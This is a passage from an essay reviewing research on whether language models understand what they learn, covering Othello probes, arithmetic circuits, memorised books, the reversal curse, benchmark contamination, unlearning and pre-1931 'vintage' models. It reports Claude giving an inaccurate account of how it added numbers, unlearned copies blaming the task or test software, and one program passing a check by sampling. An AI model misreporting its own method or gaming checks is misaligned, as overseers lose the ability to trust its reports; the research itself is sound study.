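The best-known search for an internal model of a situation concerns the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, such as E3, D3, C5, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The network learned to continue the lists with legal moves. It did so even when every game with one of the four possible opening moves was withheld from training, so it was not simply repeating games it had seen.

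Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from the network's activations, in this case whether a square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of squares.

This alone does not show that the network has a model of Othello. The list of moves determines the board, so a network that merely stored the moves would contain all the information a probe needs. A sufficiently powerful probe, trained with the right answers, could learn to work out the board from those moves, in which case the model of Othello would be in the probe and not in the network.

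One reply is that the probes failed on a network with random weights, so they needed something that training had put there. Another is that linear probes also turned out to be enough. These only take a weighted sum of the activations, so they can compute very little themselves. Li and colleagues had little success with them. Nanda and colleagues later recovered the board almost perfectly with linear probes that classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

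The strongest reply to the objection that the probe supplies the board is an intervention. Li and colleagues altered the network's activations so that a probe read one disc as having the other colour, and left the list of moves unchanged. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached it. If the probe had supplied the board, changing it inside the network should not have affected the predictions. Freeborn similarly says that a probe can show that information is present, while an intervention can show that the network uses it. Li and colleagues claimed only that the model of the board could control the network's behaviour "in certain situations".

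The probes may have supplied some of the grid structure themselves. Beckmann and Queloz mapped the directions that linear probes use for the 64 squares and found that the directions for neighbouring squares lay side by side, which could suggest that the network represents the grid. But Li and colleagues had found a fainter, more jumbled grid even with probes trained on random transformations of the moves. Nobody has yet shown that the network uses the grid.

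### One board or many rules

Later researchers mostly accept that the network encodes the board but disagree about how unified the encoding is. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its board and then reads off the legal moves. A 2024 study by Lin and others found that narrow rules carry out much of this procedure. One rule updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how long the game has lasted and favour edge squares towards the end. Nanda also noticed that the network seems to rely less on its board in the last few moves, when simpler methods may work as well.

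These findings are compatible. The network can maintain and use an internal model of the board even if it updates that model with a hundred special rules. Freeborn would call its understanding real but fractured.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the board representation is peculiar to one network, but all seven could share the same patchwork of unrelated features. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) addresses more directly whether the representation is unified. Separate probes for the 64 squares could succeed even if the directions for "my disc on D3" and "my disc on D4" had nothing in common. Probes that treat the square and the colour as distinct concepts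 find structure shared by these directions, which suggests that the encoding is more systematic than a list of 64 unrelated facts.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Ordinary addition in a language model looks more like a patchwork. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, added 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz describe several routes running in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92. Another computed the last digit, 5, and a third computed the last two digits, 95. Together they gave 95. The estimate did not need to be very accurate, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is within 5 of 92.

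When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but Claude had not used it. The model had presumably learned the explanation from text about arithmetic, and the routes it had used from having to produce correct sums. People also misdescribe how they reach answers, so the mistake does not show that Claude couldn't add. It does show that a model's description of its own method is poor evidence of that method.

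Claude's routes fall somewhere between the two adders. The rough route estimates the size of the answer, which the rule adder doesn't do. But combining the routes works poorly for longer numbers. If the model computes only the last two digits exactly, its rough total has to be within 50 of the correct sum, however large the numbers are. For a sum of about a hundred million, that means an accuracy of one part in two million, which a carrying rule doesn't need. A model can avoid this problem by writing the sum out column by column, but then it is using a different method.

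Other researchers found in 2025 that language models add numbers by using many partial rules, rather than by looking up sums or following one general rule. Freeborn counts this as partial understanding, since each partial rule captures something true about addition.

### How close a match, and to what

On Freeborn's account, a model needs to preserve only the relations that bear on the property in question, and to be accurate enough for the purpose at hand. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), a study of networks trained on games of chance, likewise defines a world model as an internal state that changes approximately as the hidden state of the world does. Neither account gives a figure for how approximate a model may be, and it is hard to see how one could, since a street map that is good enough for a pedestrian may be useless to someone laying pipes.

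The verdict therefore depends on which property someone chooses. Claude's routes match the sums of two-digit numbers very well but match addition in general much less well. Two people can agree about everything in the network and still disagree about whether it understands, because one has the first property in mind and the other the second. This need not be a problem if they say which property they mean.

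A close match may also be the work of the system's builder. In another of his cases, Freeborn trained two systems on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky. The other could only adjust the size, shape and timing of an ellipse. It estimated the Martian year at 687.05 days and the orbit's eccentricity (how far it departs from a circle) at 0.096, close to the modern figures of about 687 and 0.093. This system contains a much better model of the orbit than the first, but Freeborn had supplied the ellipse, which was Kepler's discovery. He admits that it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network.

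Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a model because it does not use the variables they expected. Linear probes for black and white nearly led to this mistake in Othello. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports a similar case in a network trained on Sudoku, a puzzle in which each digit must appear once in every row, column and box. Earlier studies of games had found one feature for each square. This network instead organised its internal state around the rows, columns and boxes, and parts of it checked the constraints on them directly. A researcher who searched only for individual squares could easily have concluded that the network had no orderly model.

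A successful search, backed by interventions, can give good evidence that a system uses an internal model. Failing to find a model is much weaker evidence that the system has none, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong thing.

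## Testing learned systems by recall and by varied questions

Most people who want to know whether a system understands something cannot look inside it, so they ask it questions, as teachers do with pupils, and judge from a few answers how it would answer others. Whether that works depends on the kinds of mistakes the system tends to make.

Suppose an examiner picks 20 of the 10,000 two-digit sums at random. A child who always forgets to add the carried 1 gets 4,500 of the 10,000 wrong, so her chance of getting all 20 right is 0.55^20, or about 1 in 156,000. A system that looks up sums in a table with a tenth of its entries missing passes about one time in eight. The exam is much better at catching the child's mistake than scattered gaps in a table. If the 20 sums come from a published book and the system has stored the answers, the exam will not reveal its errors on other sums.

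### Why short exams work for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out the assumption behind such exams in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*. The set F_h of all interpretations that people might have is small, because people misunderstand in regular ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore find a few questions that only people with the correct interpretation will answer correctly. The paper calls these questions a keystone set.

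The same questions are a valid test of language models if the set of interpretations that models might have, F_l, is the same as the set that people might have, F_h. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it would be enough if every mistake a model could make were one that a person could make. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the sham villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation.

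An exam score still predicts how such a model will do on similar questions. If it gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions, it should get about 95 per cent on others from the same source. The score is doubtful evidence that the model can do everything else that a person who passed could do.

### Defining a concept and using it

To test that step, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts, such as analogy and the sunk cost fallacy, from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to classify examples as fitting it or not, write an example that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

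The models failed 40 per cent of the writing tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not. The models also misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples. The published failure rate for this task is 55 per cent because it doubles the error rate, so that 100 per cent represents guessing.

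The size of the gap is hard to interpret because some tasks were much harder than giving a definition. In game theory, a model might have to construct a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. Gemini 2.0 failed every writing task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 passed every one in psychology. In the psychology classification task, the answer counted as correct was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post, and a sensible person could disagree with it.

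Mancoridis and colleagues also did not give the tasks to people. A critic on the forum LessWrong objects, in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not establish understanding even in people. The objection is fair, and Skemp's pupils, who learned "rules without reasons", support it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated it by requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that met this higher standard did only modestly better on further questions.

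In another experiment, which needed no human comparison, they asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it separately whether the text fitted the concept. Across nine models, the second answer contradicted the first about 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32 per cent of cases, and o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, in under 2 per cent. A student with a consistent but mistaken idea of a haiku would pass this test, so mistaken ideas of the concepts do not alone explain GPT-4o's contradictions.

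### Reciting a book

Language models can also recite far more than definitions. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if that probability was at least 1 in 1,000. This threshold is strict, because to reach it a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average.

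Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. It could write out a near-perfect copy of the *Harry Potter* book from its first few words. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 76.8 per cent of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 per cent from Grok 3, both commercial systems, counting only long, nearly exact stretches. Most of their experiments with other books and models recovered 10 per cent or less.

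The amount of text a model reproduces also depends on how researchers measure it. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Llama 2 70B reproduced about 7 per cent of the sequences from *The Great Gatsby* when it always chose the most likely next token, and about 21 per cent when less likely continuations also counted.

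These models meet the recall version of the internal reproduction criterion for whole novels, which hardly any person could do. This is not evidence for or against their understanding the novels. A model that can recite *1984* may or may not be able to explain why Winston Smith keeps a diary, and we can only find out by asking it something other than to recite the text.

### Perfect recall and useless knowledge

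Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that a model can recite a text and still fail to answer most questions about it. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with facts such as birthplace, university and employer. They trained a small language model on the biographies until it could continue them almost perfectly, then trained it to answer questions about half of the people. It answered only 9.7 per cent of questions about the other half correctly, although it had learned their biographies equally well.

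More varied text solved the problem, while larger models and longer training did not. When each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order, the model answered 96.6 per cent of questions correctly. Varying only the wording gave 41 per cent, and varying only the order of the six sentences gave 70 per cent.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why. In the model that had seen one version of each biography, a probe could not identify a person's employer from her name, but only at the point in the biography just before the employer appeared. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on this date who went to this university works here", so the name alone was not enough to retrieve the employer. In the model that had seen varied biographies, a probe could identify all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

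Both models would have scored nearly full marks on a recitation test. The experiment used small models and artificial text. Large models have probably learned most facts about famous people in usable form, because the internet describes those people in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varying the biographies of some people improved the model's answers about the others. Models are most likely to have trouble with facts that appear in only one document.

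### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a related failure, in which models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". A model may learn, for example, that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* and still be unable to say who directed it. People treat these as one fact, so the finding looked like strong evidence that the models did not understand what they had learned.

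Some tests of reversal are unfair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". Anya may be a chemist, but "Anya" is not the right answer to "Who is a chemist?" Where the reversed statement does follow, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes failures to predicting text from left to right. In its experiments, models that saw facts in both orders during training did about equally well in both directions, and their failures did not come from misunderstanding what an inverse relation is.

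Researchers can reduce the problem by training a model to fill in blanks anywhere in a sentence. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two versions of this training with ordinary training. On reversed questions about fictional celebrities, accuracy was 86 per cent with one version, 45 per cent with the other and close to zero with ordinary training. But if the first name in the sentence was never one of the blanks, accuracy fell to zero. The model seemed to store each fact and its reverse separately, and a simple probe found no consistent link between them, although a more complicated link may exist. The table adder likewise has separate entries for 47 + 38 and 38 + 47.

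Larger models still have the weakness in a milder form. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when answering without reasoning first. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored after one successful prompt, but as known only if the model answered four different questions.

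GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. Letting the model reason first cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Models also did no worse on reversed questions when they were multiple choice, which Calderon and colleagues take as a sign that the models know the association in both directions. A simpler explanation is that the choices let a model use the direction it learned. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and Oasis is among the choices, the model can check where Oasis played its first gig.

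Recall tests can mislead because a model may recite a text it cannot use, or fail to answer a question about something it has stored.

### Contamination and ways of changing the question

Contamination of a model's training text adds to the difficulty. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two forms. In the more severe form, the training text contains the test questions or near copies of them. In the milder form, it contains many questions of the same type. A model that has seen three primary school word problems may have to reason through a fourth, but after 10,000 it may solve the next with little more than a familiar pattern.

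*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports signs of contamination in 13.8 per cent of 513 questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Philosophy had the highest rate, at 66.7 per cent, but that is probably only six questions, since the sample averaged nine per subject.

Testers respond by changing the questions, for example by using new numbers, which rules out recall of the old answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary school word problems, and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that the models did worse on the variants, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. This test, called GSM-Symbolic, does not rule out the milder form of contamination, since a model may have learned the type of problem. New numbers can also make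 a problem harder.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change for only 8. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and once they accounted for this, half of those 8 changes were no longer significant. When the models could write a short program to do the arithmetic, the size of the numbers no longer made a significant difference.

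Another method is to reword the question or rename its terms, much as McDermott advised programmers to do with their labels. According to *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), if an edit changes the meaning, a model that is reasoning should change its answer, while one that is recalling may repeat the old answer; if an edit changes only the wording, the answer should stay the same. A model that gets a reworded question wrong may have relied on the original wording, but the new wording may also be harder to follow. Models scored 7 points lower on average when the MMLU questions referred to things indirectly, and people might well have found those versions harder too. A correct answer to a reworded question doesn't rule out recall either, because the model may have seen the same fact in several wordings.

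Testers can also alter the rules, for example by asking for 47 + 38 in base nine, where a column carries after eight. The answer is 86, because 7 + 8 is one nine and six ones. Stored answers from ordinary arithmetic no longer work, and the table adder gives 85. The rule adder also gives 85, although it adds correctly in base ten. An altered rule thus tests whether a system can adapt its method, which is more than most people mean by being able to add. Even a person who understands base nine may get the answer wrong by writing 5 as the last digit out of habit. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) similarly sets programming tasks in obscure languages.

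The last method is to write new questions after training has ended, which rules out recall of those particular questions. *EsoLang-Bench* reports that some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on new problems written in the style of GSM8K than on GSM8K itself. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) uses a graduate economics exam whose content was private. New questions may still be of a familiar type, and they may be harder or easier than the old ones. They also stop being new once someone publishes them and a later model trains on them.

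### Reading a drop in the score

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the model gemma-2-9b correctly answered 87.0 per cent of the 100 original problems and 79.1 per cent of the variants, a drop of 7.9 percentage points.

Luck could explain some of the drop. If the model had a 79.1 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, its score on 100 questions would typically vary by about 4 points, so a difference of at least 7.9 points in either direction would arise by chance about one time in twenty. But some problems are much easier than others, which makes the score vary less by chance. Długosz and colleagues took this into account and found the drop statistically significant.

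Suppose that the whole drop came from memorised answers. Let r be the share of the original problems whose answers the model had memorised, and assume that it did as well on the rest as on the variants. Then

r × 100 + (1 − r) × 79.1 = 87.0,

so r is 7.9/20.9, or about 0.38. The model could have memorised 38 of the 100 answers, and the score would have dropped by only 8 points, because it would have got most of those problems right anyway. A small drop is therefore compatible with a lot of memorisation. For a model that gets 98 per cent of the variants right, the drop cannot exceed 2 points even if it has memorised every original answer.

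The estimate is fragile. When Długosz and colleagues repeated the test, gemma-2-9b scored 69.0 per cent on the originals and 61.1 per cent on the variants. The drop was again 7.9 points, but the same calculation gives about 20 memorised answers instead of 38. The two teams' scores on the same 100 problems differ by 18 points, more than twice the drop.

Memorised answers may not have caused the drop. It was no longer significant when Długosz and colleagues changed the format of the worked examples they showed gemma-2-9b before each problem. They think the model was probably repeating patterns from its training text, but they cannot rule out that it is extremely sensitive to format. The drop does not show that the model cannot solve such problems, since it solved most of the variants in both tests.

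### People, and the strongest models

People also fail varied questions. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) reports an experiment in which 150 people saw three examples of each of 18 invented categories and then sorted new items. Their majority answers matched the intended category 63 per cent of the time, compared with under 6 per cent for guessing. To count as understanding, then, a model should not have to pass a test that most people would fail.

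This reply has limits. Skemp took his pupils' mistake about the area of a field as a sign of poor understanding, even if such mistakes are common. If failing a varied question counts against a pupil, it should count against a model too. The people in the sorting experiment also made systematic mistakes, such as confusing two categories that differed only in whether an edge was clean or fuzzy. This supports the claim that human errors follow patterns, so a few well-chosen questions can reveal more about a person than about a system whose errors follow none.

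Stronger models are now much less sensitive to variation. Earlier studies found that reordering the premises cut accuracy by over 30 per cent and adding a single clause cut it by up to 65 per cent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used. Only GPT-4o mini, a small older model, collapsed when the problems contained distracting material, and changes in wording and format had little effect on the stronger models.

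Researchers disagree about what this improvement means. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, in which reasoning models did well on visual puzzles by using surface shortcuts. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses separate critical results from Apple as the product of a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the models mostly do what he calls "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that failures found in small models may not occur in the latest ones.

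Varied school problems can't settle this dispute, because the strongest models get nearly all of them right and memorised answers would hardly raise their scores. Unsolved problems are a better test, because a model can't recall a solution that nobody has found. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Kambhampati can still say that it combined familiar steps, though mathematicians often do that too. But one solved problem doesn't show how often a model would succeed on others, which an exam is supposed to measure.

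## Testing learned systems by removing the answer

A model can't solve an unsolved problem by recall, but its failure may only mean that the problem is very hard. Researchers have therefore tried to rule out recall on solved problems by keeping the solution out of the model. This is the deletion test, applied to a system whose memory people can alter. One method is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a chosen piece of knowledge from a finished model while keeping the rest. Another is to build a vintage model, which learns only from text written before a chosen date, so its training text should not contain the answer.

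### Unlearning twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried unlearning on 20 classic algorithms, including Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others and Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest routes through a network. They used three models whose weights anyone can download and change: Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion weights each, and Gemma-4-12B, with 12 billion. The Instruct model answers straight away, while the other two reason at length first.

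For each algorithm, the researchers trained a separate copy of each model to stop revealing the algorithm. To get examples of the model not knowing the answer, they took questions such as what Dijkstra's algorithm is for, replaced the name with a random string, let the original model answer, and then put the real name back. About 3,000 of these examples taught the copy to profess ignorance. The method applies McDermott's advice about meaningless labels to training.

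Next, the copy answered 40 to 60 questions about the algorithm many times, and another model rewarded every readable answer that revealed nothing about it. Each answer had to begin by claiming to remember the algorithm, so that the copy could not succeed just by learning to open with a refusal. Ordinary exercises in mathematics and programming helped to preserve its other abilities. When the researchers later asked new questions about the algorithms, 90 to 96 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, revealed nothing.

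The copy then got a programming task that required the missing algorithm. It had to invent a method that ran at a stated speed, with up to 20 rounds to test and submit code. After each failed submission, the same copy, acting as a checker, explained what had gone wrong. The copy made 128 attempts with the task alone, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step description. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 20 algorithms the model produced at least once.

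| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After, no hint | After, general hint | After, step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% (19) | 30.1% (10) | 38.8% (13) | 72.5% (20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% (17) | 6.6% (6) | 13.3% (9) | 46.6% (16) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% (20) | 35.2% (11) | 40.5% (14) | 73.2% (20) |

There were nine algorithms that no model recovered without a hint, and most of them are hard. Eighteen of the algorithms are needed for problems that a Chinese programming site rates by difficulty. By those ratings, the models recovered 11 of the 12 easiest algorithms but none of the six hardest.

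The exception among the easy ones is the majority vote algorithm, which finds the item that fills more than half of a long list while using almost no memory. It keeps one candidate and a counter. A matching item adds one to the counter, and any other item subtracts one. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. For the list A, B, A, C, A, the final candidate is A. The majority item is always the final candidate because each subtraction cancels one item against a different one, and there are too few other items to cancel every copy of it. Like the domino proof, this takes a minute to follow and could take hours to find. The site's rating probably reflects how easy it is for programmers who have seen it before.

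One of Gemma's programs passed this task without using the algorithm. It picked 64 places in the list and counted how often the item at each one occurred, which finds the majority item unless somebody has arranged the list to defeat it. The task required a method that works for every list, so the researchers, who read every accepted program, did not count it as a success.

### One algorithm at three levels of help

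Strassen's algorithm multiplies two square matrices, or grids of numbers. Multiplying two 2 × 2 grids in the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The method still works if each entry is itself a grid, so a program can cut large grids into quarters, and those into quarters again, and save an eighth of the multiplications each time. For n × n grids, the work grows roughly as n^2.81 instead of n^3.

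The seven products look arbitrary. If A and B are the two grids and the subscripts give the row and column of a quarter, the top right quarter of the answer should be A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. Strassen gets it as

A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂) + (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂,

where the two A₁₁B₂₂ terms cancel. This takes two multiplications, like the ordinary way, but both products also help to make other quarters of the answer.

Given only the task, none of the three unlearned copies found the seven-multiplication method in 128 attempts, even though the task asked for a running time of n^(log2 7), from which anyone who knows how such running times arise can infer the seven multiplications. The general hint suggested cutting the grids into quarters and using fewer than eight multiplications, but every attempt still failed. The step-by-step hint listed all seven products and how to combine them. With it, Gemma succeeded in 88.3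 per cent of attempts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking in 25 per cent and Qwen3-4B-Instruct in none. A copy given this last hint only had to turn instructions into code, so success showed that it could program but not that it could regain the method it had lost.

Only Gemma's result provides much evidence about the deletion's effect, because the two Qwen models never solved the task without hints even before unlearning. Gemma solved it in 60.9 per cent of attempts before unlearning and in none afterwards without step-by-step instructions.

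The general hint for Dijkstra's algorithm revealed much more. It was to go, at each step, to the unvisited point that seems closest to the start and update the distances to its neighbours. That is nearly the whole method, just as "look at the colours" is nearly the whole domino proof. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 55.5 per cent of attempts without a hint, 70.3 per cent with the general hint and 85.9 per cent with step-by-step instructions. The averages in the table therefore combine results from hints that gave very different amounts of help.

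### How far to trust the deletion

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate after unlearning as an approximate upper bound on what a model could reinvent, because unlearning may hide knowledge without erasing it, and whatever is left can help the model. A model that had never been trained on the algorithm should therefore do no better. After Gemma was made to unlearn Dijkstra's algorithm, about a quarter of its answers to questions about the algorithm still revealed something, and it solved the task in 88.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 52.3 per cent before unlearning. Some of that success was probably recall.

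The argument works only if unlearning does no other damage. Gemma's average score on a mathematics competition fell from 82.2 to 68.0 per cent. More seriously, the training may have discouraged some of the ideas that a rederivation needs. An answer about Dijkstra's algorithm received no reward if it stated the central mechanism, even if it derived that mechanism afresh. It also received none if it suggested finding shortest routes with Prim's algorithm, a related method that connects all the points of a network using the least total length of links, or with a priority queue, a list that returns its smallest item first.

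In one failed run, a Qwen copy considered using a priority queue but dropped the idea because it belonged to Prim's algorithm. After 20 rounds it was still submitting a slower method, and it suggested that the task might contain a mistake. It may have been unable to make the connection or may have learned to avoid it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the copies did much better with hints, so they had not simply learned to refuse such tasks. But this shows only that they could use the idea when given it. Rederiving a deleted item depends on links between that item and the system's other knowledge, so it is hard to delete the item thoroughly without cutting those links.

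Working longer didn't help the copies find more algorithms. Without a checker, they wrote less in each round and sometimes gave up or blamed the testing software. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 20.5 per cent of attempts without a checker, 30.1 per cent when it checked its own work and 36.6 per cent when a stronger model checked it, but it recovered ten algorithms in all three cases.

The researchers say it is unclear whether their findings hold for larger models. They did not try unlearning on any model with more than 12 billion weights, and many current models are far larger. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the strongest models, because the companies that own them do not release the weights.

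### Blocking the name

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test that left the weights unchanged. They prevented models from writing the algorithm's name, its common misspellings and the names of related algorithms by blocking the tokens with which those names begin. They tested the two reasoning models from the main experiment and two larger ones, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The average success rate without hints fell from about 88 to 65 per cent.

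Sometimes the effect was complete. One task was to find the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Qwen3-4B-Thinking usually solved it by naming the Stoer–Wagner algorithm and writing it out. With the name blocked, it never solved the task. In one attempt, it found only the lowest-weight set of links that cuts off a single point, which is an easier problem.

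This suggests that a name helps a model find what it has stored. Both larger models still produced all 20 algorithms at least once, so the result doesn't show that they understand nothing beyond the name. The block also interferes with ordinary writing. For Dijkstra's algorithm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking could not use the single letter "d", among other tokens, though a programmer might use it for a distance. Across all the algorithms, the blocks lowered scores on general tests by 3.7 points in programming and 6 points in mathematics, so this interference probably explains some of the fall but not most of it.

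### Models that never read the answer

In principle, a vintage model avoids the problem of incomplete unlearning. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. People now call this kind of challenge the Einstein test.

In a detailed version from May 2026, a committee of experts would pick a historical breakthrough that the system's builders do not know in advance, and collect the knowledge available before it. The system learns only from that collection. The committee tells it which problems troubled scientists at the time, without stressing the clues that turned out to matter. The system may ask for experimental results, which the experts supply if scientists of the period had them or could have obtained them. The system passes if its theory is equivalent to the historical one or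 better. These rules settle what the phrase "internal means" leaves open by allowing the system to get new observations but not to be told the answer.

How much a cutoff date removes from the training text depends on the discovery. Text from before 1911 includes Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, so a system trained on it would start from roughly where he did. However, the existing vintage models are much too weak for the challenge.

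The best known of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several such models on a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. Talkie scored 49.8 per cent, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.55 billion weights. Michael Hla's GPT-1900, which has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on text written before 1900, scored 32.3 per cent, while guessing would score 25 per cent.

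The modern wording of the test is part of the reason. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the questions in older prose, GPT-1900 gained about four points and GPT-2 XL lost seven. The old text is also poor training material because computers have to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on such scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. If a vintage model failed to find general relativity today, we would learn little about whether language models can understand physics.

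Levine and colleagues gave talkie an easier challenge, writing programs in Python. Its training text predates digital computers, so it had no Python to recall. It was given a few example programs and 100 tries at each problem. All its correct answers were one-line programs, such as adding two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the best one, the prompt included a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

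Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood inverse functions, and it does show that a model can produce a correct program without having read any. But a system that copied the example and changed one symbol at random would also find the decoder occasionally, and 100 tries give it many chances. Succeeding on the first attempt with many kinds of inverse would be much better evidence of understanding.

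### What leaks into old text

A cutoff date for training text doesn't guarantee that a model contains no later information. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, an early version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version contains a little information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This information can come from modern documents with wrong dates, or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

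Luo and colleagues measured the leakage by asking vintage models about historical events from 1700 to 2025. By a lenient count, the conversational version of talkie answered correctly on 53.3 per cent of the events before its cutoff date and 0.9 per cent of those after it, or roughly nine out of 1,025. By a strict count, which also required the right year, it got none of the later events right. These leakage rates are low, but a single leak on the relevant subject could spoil a test of rediscovery.

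They also found that their own model, which was meant to stop at 1913, contained some information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to the library catalogue, which dated some journals by the year they began, so later volumes passed the filter. This is a particular danger for the Einstein test, because a scientific journal founded in 1869 could pass with every discovery it reported over the following century.

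Modern knowledge can also enter a model after its main training. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models wrote, and talkie learned to do so from a modern model's judgements. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date is much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that this does not reliably remove later knowledge.

A stronger vintage model may come soon. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues hoped to release one that summer that would be comparable to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-weight talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, so the new model had apparently not appeared. Levine and colleagues estimate that over a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough to train a model similar to the original ChatGPT.

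### Hiding the names of discoveries

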